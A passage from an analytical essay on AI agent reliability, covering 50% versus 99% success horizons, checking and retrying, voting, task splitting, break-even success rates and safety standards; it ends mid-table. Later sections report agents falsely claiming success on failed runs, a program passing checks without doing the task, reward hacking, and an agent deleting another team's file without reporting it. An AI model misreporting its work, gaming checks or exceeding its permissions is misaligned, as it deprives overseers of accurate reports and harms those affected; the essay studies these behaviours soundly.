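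The strong results on tool faults also deserve some caution, because the test seems mild. It triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test program retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults survive all three retries, so the agent would have to deal with a failure in about 2% of calls.

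The small number of airline tasks also limits precision. If a model's successes on one task drop from five in five runs to three, its consistency score falls by 0.037. The conference version also corrects a mistake in this score, so consistency figures quoted from an earlier preprint may be wrong.

Broken tasks probably don't explain the weak consistency. Every model was more accurate on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50, and almost all scored better on predictability and safety, but consistency did not reliably improve.

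The results on predictability may matter most for unsupervised work, because an agent that recognises its likely failures can pass those tasks to a person and complete the rest at a higher success rate. On tau-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 showed a modest ability to do so. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors at separating the two, even though their average confidence became more accurate.

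### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models in the Princeton study generally had better calibrated confidence, held up better under changed conditions and broke fewer rules, but they were often less consistent than small ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more. Small models may also score as more consistent because they fail more tasks on every run, which the scoring formula counts as consistency. The overall scores don't separate these two explanations, but the study found a similar pattern on GAIA, where some models became more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they failed them every time.

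Reasoning models were more reliable on average than models that answer without extended reasoning. Their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy, and they were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on tau-bench. The comparison is slightly unfair to reasoning models because the other models were set to pick the most likely next token each time, which removes most of the randomness. The companies that provide reasoning models don't allow that setting on them.

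*Humanity's First Exam* found that letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer made it far more reliable on easy maths questions but barely helped with images. Longer reasoning could therefore lengthen the 99% horizon a great deal for one job and not at all for another.

Li and colleagues tested later models on 507 office tasks, and their results on consistency are more hopeful. Of the tasks that GPT-5.4 solved at least once in 20 runs, it solved 28% every time. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 64%, although its overall success rate was seven percentage points lower. Faulty replies from the simulated customer may have lowered GPT-5.4's figure, but even the worst-case correction would raise it only to 47%.

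Consistency can evidently improve a lot from one model to another without any gain in accuracy. That supports the Princeton group's claim that the two are separate, and counts against any suggestion that consistency has stopped improving. But two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Kimi-K3, also tested in 2026, succeeded on every attempt at only 14% of the tasks it could solve.

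### Turning the gap into a delay

If the 50% and 99% horizons grow at the same steady rate, the delay between them is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap factor:

delay = doubling time × log2(gap factor)

The table applies this to the three curves from the worked example of an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Curve | Gap factor at 99% | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months | Delay for 99.9%, at 3.6 months |
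|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months | 34 months |
| Log-logistic | 207 | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months | 42 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1,160 | 10.2 | 37 months | 71 months | 57 months |

If the 50% horizon reaches one work week in November 2026, the 99% horizon would reach a work week in September 2028, March 2029 or December 2029, depending on the choice of curve. These dates span only 15 months, even though the gap factors differ widely, because a gap twice as large adds only one doubling time to the delay. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would change the middle estimate by less than three months.

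That reanalysis concerns past growth, but the calculation depends on growth over the next two or three years. A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons* reported that pace early in 2026 and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A return to the older seven-month doubling time would nearly double the delays. Moss also found that four trend shapes fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so steady exponential growth is an assumption.

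The gap factor must also stay fixed. If it doesn't, the relevant doubling time is the 99% horizon's. In the table of METR's models, the 80% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with a little over three for the 50% horizon. If the 99% horizon also doubled every five months, closing a 207-fold gap would take more than three years. On METR's separate slopes, the implied 99% horizon has been getting shorter, so no date can be projected.

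The forecast would also be wrong if agents had a lapse rate above 1%, meaning that they failed more than 1% of the time regardless of the task's length. They would then have no 99% horizon, however long their 50% horizon grew, unless the lapses became rarer too.

Even a correct forecast would apply only to work like METR's tasks. For everyday research at two AI companies, Naam estimates 80% horizons far below METR's, based partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). His comparison probably exaggerates the difference. He extrapolates METR's chart to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times the OpenAI estimate. With a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the gap factor would be only 1.5, well below any in METR's published data. With a gap factor of 5, the 80% horizon would be eight hours, or about 40 times the OpenAI estimate. Closing that difference would still take more than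 five doublings, or about 19 months at the recent pace.

Researchers can test the forecast long before 2028 by tracking how often agents fail tasks of a fixed length. On a typical METR curve, each doubling of the 50% horizon cuts the odds of failing a task of any given length by about 45%. The failure rate on five-minute tasks should then fall from 5% to 1% in about ten months, and from 1% to 0.1% in another 14. Nguyen and Fithian already plot success at fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against release date. With enough sound short tasks, the same plot would show whether failures are becoming rarer as fast as forecast.

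## What outside checks, voting and splitting a task can add

On the system view, developers can get reliable results from an unreliable agent by checking each result and retrying when it fails, having several runs vote on an answer, or splitting a task into parts. Checking works only if the check rejects nearly all bad work, voting only if the right answer is the most common one, and splitting only if the parts fit back together.

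### Checking and retrying

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and a check accepts good work with probability a and bad work with probability b. The share of accepted work that is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If an agent succeeds 50% of the time and the check never rejects good work, accepted work is right 95% of the time when the check accepts 5% of bad work. Reaching 99% requires a check that accepts only about 1% of bad work. A check that rejects some good work can be just as reliable if it accepts proportionally less bad work, because only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters. However, the agent then needs more attempts.

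| Agent's success rate | Largest b for 99% reliability | Largest b for 99.9% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 19% | 1.9% |

A more reliable agent can reach the same target with a weaker check. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a check that catches four-fifths of its failures is just about enough to reach 99% reliability.

Retrying after each rejection doesn't make accepted work more reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of delivering a right answer within N attempts as

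(pa/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = pa + (1 − p)b is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt. The first factor is the reliability of accepted work, and N doesn't affect it. The second is the chance that the check accepts at least one attempt. With p at 50% and b at 5%, a single attempt delivers right work 50% of the time, wrong work 2.5% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. Allowing four attempts raises right deliveries to 90%, but it also raises wrong ones to 4.5%. Those wrong deliveries are silent failures.

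The formula applies to one task, or to many equally hard ones. Retries do more harm if the agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the others, because each retry on an impossible task gives bad work another chance to pass the check. If b is 5%, 95% of accepted work is correct with one attempt per task, 84% with up to four, and 61% with up to 20. Anyone who automates tasks of varying difficulty should therefore limit retries.

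A check can also block good work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found that a single attempt by one agent fixed 32.5% of issues. When a language model had to approve each fix, the share fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes. Iyengar counts every rejection as a failure, but an unsupervised agent may do less harm by delivering nothing than by delivering a bad fix.

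### How often checks accept bad work

Wang and colleagues recommend measuring b on the agent's own errors, because a check can have high overall accuracy and still have a high b. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a check that accepts everything is 95% accurate, but its b is 100% because it accepts every error.

Language models used as judges accept a lot of bad work. Iyengar found that eight such judges accepted, on average, 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports 84% and 34% for another model on the same problems. It also reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases could raise the share of wrong answers accepted to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 15% for GPT-4o.

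Tests that run the agent's code are usually stricter, but they can miss errors too. Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a larger set of tests for the same problems. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this share rose almost perfectly in step with ability, probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. Developers therefore can't assume that a check will work as well for a new model as it did for last year's. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, an agent that searches for inputs likely to expose errors. One such input revealed a fault in a program that had passed a benchmark's whole test suite.

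Tests written by a language model often have the opposite fault. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that these tests rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs. Discarding any test suite that rejected known correct solutions cut that rate to 5% or less, and the remaining suites still rejected 83% to 100% of wrong programs.

The last column of the table applies each pair of rates to an agent that succeeds half the time.

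| Check | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Accepted work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, maths (Iyengar) | 93% | 51% | 65% |
| Model judge, maths (*Checking the Checkers*) | 84% | 34% | 71% |
| Original HumanEval tests, GPT-4o's programs (Iyengar) | 100% | 31% | 76% |
| Original HumanEval tests, Vicuna-7B's programs (Iyengar) | 100% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Model-written tests, after screening (*Judging Is Not Enumerating*) | at least 95% | 0% to 17% | at least 85% |

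Only the best of the screened tests could reach 99%. Iyengar's answers and programs come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Today's judges are probably better, but today's agents probably also make errors that are harder to spot.

#### Adding more judges

If two checks each accepted 5% of bad work and their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.25% of it. But model judges' errors are far from independent. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong maths answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% if the errors had been independent. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading models used as judges are worth about two independent votes.

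A majority vote among judges reinforces the verdict most of them would give individually. On the maths problems, replacing one judge's verdict with a majority vote of nine made little difference, raising the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of right ones from 93% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. Developers therefore need to test whether more judges help on their own kind of work.

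#### Checking what an agent has done

Judging an agent is harder when the only evidence is the agent's own account. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failed runs in the airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of those in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. That fits the idea that outside checks discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks had such a check, and they may have differed in other ways.

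Advani then used five models as judges to separate these false successes from real ones. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept runs as real successes when they ended with a confident statement of success. A simple classifier trained on the words in the transcripts scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

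The paper also reports that, when each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in its test and about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of the false successes in its test by flagging 10% of the runs.

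Among runs that ended in a real or false success, about 93% were real. Setting aside the 10% that the classifier rated most suspicious would raise this to about 98%. Setting aside 20% would raise it to 99%, but a person would then have to review a fifth of the work. The classifier did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so each new kind of work would need its own labelled examples.

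Wang and colleagues argue that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent didn't use. *OpenComputer* (2026) supports this with 120 computer tasks whose results people also graded. A program that inspected the final state of the software agreed with the people on 113 tasks, while a model that read the agent's reasoning and actions agreed on 95. Much of the evidence, such as earlier terminal output, was never on the screen at one time. The program still disagreed with people on about 6% of tasks. If most of those disagreements were bad work that it accepted, that is too many for a 99% standard.

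#### Tests that check the wrong thing

A test can work as designed and still not measure what the user wants. METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. Some working code doesn't meet a project's standards, and the agents had no chance to revise, so this doesn't mean that half the changes were broken. But a company that wants code ready to merge can't rely on those tests alone.

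Tests can also be too narrow. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects often check for one particular change, so they can reject other valid solutions.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, found 28 faults in its own checks. Of these, 24 caused the checks to reject good work and two caused them to accept bad work. In one of those two cases, a 134-line program got full marks on a fluid-simulation task without simulating anything, by evaluating formulas printed in the task's specification and setting a diagnostic value to zero. Faults that let bad work pass may be more common than the count suggests, because people investigate an unexpected failure more readily than a pass.

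### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

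MAKER treats each move as a separate task. A model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a model is right with probability p and all its errors produce the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

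Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting all s steps right. The table shows the results for a million steps.

| Required lead (k) | 90% accuracy per step | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| 3 | 0% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning that made roughly one error per thousand moves. Voting also takes few model calls for what it achieves. At 99% accuracy per step, a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 calls per step, and the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

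Voting lengthens the 50% and 99% horizons by the same factor, as repairing a constant share of errors does, so their ratio stays at 69. But the gap matters less when the 99% horizon is long enough for the job. If each step is 99% accurate, requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes lengthens the 99% horizon from one step to about 965,000.

#### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting corrects errors that vary from run to run, but if most runs make the same error, voting usually selects it. Suppose the model gets one of the task's million steps right only 40% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. If voting stops when one answer leads by four votes, it picks the right answer for that step 16% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 16% of the time. Raising the required lead to eight lowers that limit to 4%.

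In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen Hanoi moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But across the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Accuracy fell to around 90% once answers passed about 700 tokens, probably because the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

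Harder problems produce far more shared errors. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved problems from a competition maths set 27% of the time on average. A majority vote over many samples raised this to about 43%, although at least one sample was right on 98% of the problems. So for more than half the problems, the model sometimes found the right answer but more often gave a wrong one.

Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of combining them. Iyengar found that adding a second model to Llama-3-8B raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by 1.6 percentage points. The gain would have been five points if the models' failures had been independent. All 175 agent systems tested on SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 issues.

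Letting the models debate their answers isn't a reliable fix either. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) notes that messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

#### When there are no small steps

The Hanoi prompt gave the models the strategy, so they only had to carry it out. A short program could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can execute a very long task. In real work, finding the right steps is often the main difficulty. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version that divides up large multiplications by itself, but they leave open whether there are important problems that no system can divide this way.

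Voting on larger pieces of work becomes impractical because two runs rarely produce the same result. By their formula, at 99% accuracy per step, voting on blocks of 100 steps costs 2.7 times as much as voting on single steps, and voting on blocks of 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much. Two good reports or programs may not share a single line, so voting on them also requires a check for which ones are equivalent, and that check can fail.

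### Splitting a task into parts

Splitting can help even without voting if agents become more likely to fail as a run goes on. Suppose the hazard within a run follows a Weibull curve with shape k, and an agent completes the whole task with probability P. If n fresh runs each do an equal part, the chance that all of them succeed is

P^(n^(1 − k))

Splitting multiplies the negative logarithm of the success probability by n^(1 − k). The table shows the effect on a task with a 50% success rate.

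| Hazard within a run | Two parts | Four parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 61% | 71% | 80% |

Some people on online forums argue that splitting a task must hurt, because Hamilton's Weibull fits to METR's data put k below 1. They reason that an agent that has got through the start of a task is past the part where it is most likely to fail, and that a fresh agent would face that risk again.

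But the fitted curve compares different tasks rather than tracking a single run. Zhao showed that a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within runs, so under the same fit, splitting a task could lower a 50% success rate to 30% or raise it to 71%.

In the earlier example, half the tasks are hard and half are easy, with constant failure rates of 50% and 5% per hour, so the agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks and 44% of four-hour tasks. By the forum argument, splitting each four-hour task into four one-hour parts would lower success to 28% (72.5% to the fourth power). But success stays at 44%, because each part has the same hourly failure rate as the whole task.

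Limited direct evidence suggests that splitting a task helps. Zhao's models did the same steps less accurately inside a longer task, and Zhao cites other work in which models did worse on independent subtasks when they had to handle several together. But those problems were artificial and had clean boundaries. The parts of a real task need handoffs, and each handoff can lose information. In the table's best case for four parts, splitting raises success from 50% to 71%, but three handoffs that each succeed 89% of the time would cancel the gain.

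#### Checking between the parts

Splitting a task helps more when each part has its own check, because the agent then has to redo only the failed part instead of the whole task. If the hazard is constant, an agent has a 6% chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon. The table assumes perfect handoffs, a check that never rejects good work, and retries until the check accepts something. The last column gives the average work done, including failed attempts, as a multiple of the task's length.

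| Method | Final result right, b = 5% | Final result right, b = 1% | Work done, b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 57% | 87% | 9.1 |
| Four parts, each checked | 82% | 96% | 1.9 |
| 16 parts, each checked | 86% | 97% | 1.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions. Even with 16 parts, b must be about 0.3% to reach 99% reliability, so a split task still needs a very good check.

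#### Parts that pass while the whole fails

A check on each part can miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

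Teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7, about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at three points. A model's results on one task therefore don't predict how a team of its copies will do on another.

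Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed. Programmers often treated a fault outside their own part as someone else's responsibility. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and attempted fixes, the average difference between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to four. That is good evidence that missing checks caused much of the harm, though another model labelled these behaviours from transcripts and knew how each run had ended. On the news task, the behaviours clearly explained the difference only for Opus 4.7.

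The two goals conflicted, so the scores measure both which goal the agents favoured and how well they worked. The 59 points therefore don't measure a fall in the success rate on ordinary tasks.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent that was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams using every model back to about the level of single agents. On the news task, it brought teams close to that level with four of the five models, but Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind.

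## What success rate unsupervised work requires

The success rate an unsupervised agent needs depends mainly on how much harm an uncaught failure does compared with the benefit of a success. An agent that drafts picture captions can fail far more often than one that pays invoices.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a successful run is worth V, a failure that nobody catches loses L, and each run costs c. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average return per run is

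pV − (1 − p)L − c

This is positive when

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

In the table, V is $100 and c is $5. The last column shows the longest task on which an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach the break-even rate, calculated from a typical METR log-logistic curve.

| Loss from an uncaught failure (L) | Break-even success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 52.5% | 14 h |
| $2,000 | 95.5% | 28 min |
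| $10,000 | 99.1% | 4.3 min |
| $100,000 | 99.9% | 18 s |

The cost of running the agent hardly matters once failures are expensive. With L at $10,000, a free agent would still need 99.0%.

The last column makes short tasks look more favorable than they are because it keeps V at $100, and a four-minute task is rarely worth that much. At $75 an hour, a five-minute task is worth about $6. Even an agent that costs nothing to run and succeeds 99% of the time is then worth using only if an uncaught failure costs less than about $620. Many mistaken refunds cost less than that, but a wrong dose of medicine could cost far more.

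#### Paying a person to review

An unsupervised agent can make money and still be the wrong choice, because the same agent with a reviewer might make more. Suppose a review costs r and catches every failure. The company then loses nothing on bad results except the cost of producing and reviewing them. Skipping the review pays only when

p > 1 − r/L

If a review costs $20, that rate is 80% for a loss of $100, 99% for $2,000 and 99.8% for $10,000. All three are higher than the break-even rates in the table. A reviewed run pays for itself if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. So for a loss of $2,000, review is the best arrangement for any agent that succeeds between 25% and 99% of the time.

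As agents improve, the company pays more for each failure that review catches. At a 99% success rate, it pays for 100 reviews, or $2,000, to catch one failure. At 99.9%, it pays $20,000. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully when almost everything they see is fine. If they catch only a share d of the failures, the success rate above which skipping review costs less becomes 1 − r/(dL). For a reviewer who misses half the failures, that rate falls from 99% to 98%.

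#### What volume changes

Under this formula, the required success rate doesn't depend on the number of runs. An agent that does 10,000 runs a day at a 99% success rate fails 100 times a day. If each success is worth $100 (V), each run costs $5 (c) and each failure loses $2,000 (L), those failures cost $200,000 a day, and the company still comes out $740,000 ahead.

Volume can change L. One wrong invoice takes a phone call to fix, but fixing 100 a day may take a whole department. Higher volume also makes rare, very expensive failures more frequent. Suppose one failure in 1,000 costs $10 million instead of $2,000. The average loss per failure rises to about $12,000, and the break-even success rate rises from 95.5% to 99.2%. At 99% success, a company would expect a $10 million failure every 27 years if it did ten runs a day, and every ten days if it did 10,000. A small pilot would almost certainly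 include no such failure, so an estimate of L based on it would be too low.

### Thresholds people have stated

The formula helps in judging thresholds stated without a derivation. In a note on the limits of its work, METR puts the required success rate at 98% or more for some tasks that are critical and hard to verify. Leaving out run costs, 98% is the break-even rate when a failure costs 49 times what a success is worth. The reader who commented on Marcus's post put the threshold for commercial use between 95% and 99.9%, which implies a ratio between 19 and 999. Each of these ratios is plausible for only some kinds of work.

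Epoch AI has accepted a much lower success rate for one of its own tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try "most of the time", and that Epoch now partly automates that step. Presumably this works because a colleague can spot a bad chart in seconds, and few failures go unnoticed.

### Safety standards

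Engineers have set numerical limits on failure for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as one that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the limits below on the probability of failure per demand, meaning each time the system has to act.

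| Level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, if they come more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

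99% success is only the boundary between the two lowest levels on the per-demand scale, which covers systems that have to act at most once a year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* explains that engineers work out the permitted failure rate from how often the demand arises and how rare an accident has to be. If pressure gets too high once in ten years and society tolerates an accident once in 1,000 years, a system that works 99% of the times it is needed is good enough.

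An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day belongs in the hourly column. Even SIL 1 would then allow it only one dangerous failure in about 42 million requests.

#### Converting a horizon into a failure rate

In Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a hazard rate of ln(2)/16, or about 4.3% per hour. That is more than 4,000 times SIL 1's upper limit of one in 100,000 per hour, but the comparison is misleading.

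METR counts every failure, including an unfinished program or a file in the wrong format, whereas Omron specifies that the standard's hourly figure covers only dangerous failures. If one agent failure in 1,000 were dangerous, the agent's rate of dangerous failures would be about four times the SIL 1 limit. The actual share depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can only write drafts may have no dangerous failures, for example, so the share can't be calculated from a success horizon.

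The agent's half-life is also measured in the hours a human would need for the work, as the Forethought essay specifies, while safety engineers use clock hours. If the agent does 16 hours of human work in two hours, its hazard rate is about 35% per clock hour. Ord no longer thinks the hazard is constant, so a single hourly rate is a rough summary at best.

Adding an agent to a safety system would also leave less of the allowed failure rate for the other components. Schneider Electric notes that the hourly failure rates of every component in a chain, from sensor to switch, add up, and that the total has to stay within the limit. In a safer design, the agent runs the process and a separate, much simpler device handles the emergency stop.

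#### Aircraft, cars and the EU AI Act

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on failures that do more harm. Under US and European certification guidance for large airliners, a failure that would typically cause a crash must have an average probability of around one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit is one in 10 million for a hazardous but survivable failure and one in 100,000 for a major one. The break-even formula likewise requires a higher p when L is larger. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a crash, however unlikely that failure is, which would rule out an unsupervised agent with no backup.

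Rules for driverless cars more often set the standard by human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" and gives no number. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating a 99% success rate on a benchmark takes many runs.

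The EU's AI Act sets no success rate either. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently. The provider must choose the accuracy measure and declare the result in the instructions for use. However high its success rate, the system must also be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, though in most cases nobody has to approve each result.

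### People as the bar

People fail as well, and for most work the realistic alternative to an agent is a person. If the person costs w and succeeds with probability q, the agent is the better choice when

p > q − (w − c) / (V + L)

With w at $60, c at $5 and V at $100, the agent can be up to 27.5 percentage points less reliable than the person if a failure costs $100, 2.6 points if it costs $2,000, and only half a point if it costs $10,000. For high-stakes work, then, a company needs to know its own people's success rate very precisely.

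One forum analysis used METR's data on human success rates to compare agents with people at each task length. On the fitted curves, METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. GPT-5's curve was above the testers' for tasks of up to about four and a half hours and below it for longer ones. The curves crossed at 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5, because its curve had almost the same slope as the testers'.

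The analyst warned against taking the 800,000-year figure literally and showed how much it depends on the human success rate. On METR's human curve, people complete 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people completed half of them, the task length up to which Opus 4.5 beats people would fall to 36 minutes.

#### What the human curve implies at 99%

The same fit gives people a 99% horizon of under two seconds. Hamilton's Weibull curve gives an even shorter one. *The Half-Life Tax* puts his k for people at about 0.37, which, with a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, implies a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. Nobody can read a task in that time. A company that used either curve to set its reliability standard would have to conclude, wrongly, that people can't do any job reliably.

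Hamilton (2026) reads the low k more favourably. In an update on 3 February, he wrote that GPT-5 and Opus now had about the same scale parameter (the other number that defines a Weibull curve) as people. The models' k was still higher than people's, which he took as a hint that people are better at correcting errors, if the Weibull is the right model. But a curve fitted across different tasks can't show what happens during one task, and the way METR collected its human data offers more ordinary explanations for the low k.

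METR's pay scheme gave testers a reason to give up early, and quitting alone could produce much of the decline. If 8% of the remaining testers gave up each hour, only about half would reach the end of an eight-hour task, even if none made a mistake. According to METR's note, testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so METR leaves failed attempts out of its estimates of human time.

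METR's later comparison of different fields, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), treats a low human success rate as a sign that a task is harder and adjusts the task's estimated length to match. This is sensible for placing tasks on a difficulty scale, but it doesn't show how reliable a motivated expert would be. To find out, evaluators could tell both experts and agents to keep checking their work until they were confident, then compare the results.

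Even then, the two failure rates wouldn't be directly comparable. When a tester gives up, METR knows about the failure at once. An agent's failure is more harmful when it hands in a wrong answer with a confident summary, because the error may go unnoticed.

### Failures that look like successes

When an agent reports that it couldn't do a task, the company loses the cost of the run and some time. When it reports success and is wrong, the company loses L. If a share s of failures are silent and the others cost nothing extra, the break-even rate becomes

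p > (sL + c) / (V + sL)

| Share of failures that are silent | Break-even rate, L = $2,000 | Break-even rate, L = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 91.4% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 52.5% |

An agent that reports nine in ten of its failures can be useful at a success rate that would lose the company money if every failure were silent. With L at $2,000, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports all but one in 50 of its failures earns an average of $58 per run before running costs. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time but reports none of its failures loses an average of $5 per run.

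Real agents are far from the bottom row. Advani's customer-service agents claimed success in nearly half of their failed airline and retail runs. Teaching agents to recognise and admit failure could therefore make them safe to leave alone sooner than another doubling of the 50% horizon would. This would help only if they did not also start reporting failure on work they had done correctly, since each false alarm loses V.

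### Cheating

Most silent failures are ordinary mistakes, but some come from cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check without doing the task. Cheating is especially bad for unsupervised work because it gets past the check meant to catch failures.

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and going beyond what the agent has permission to do. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that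 another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table gives rates for seven models. Those for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column assumes that the agent fails only by cheating, that nobody catches the cheating, and that runs are free.

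| Model | Runs with cheating | Unsupervised runs pay if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
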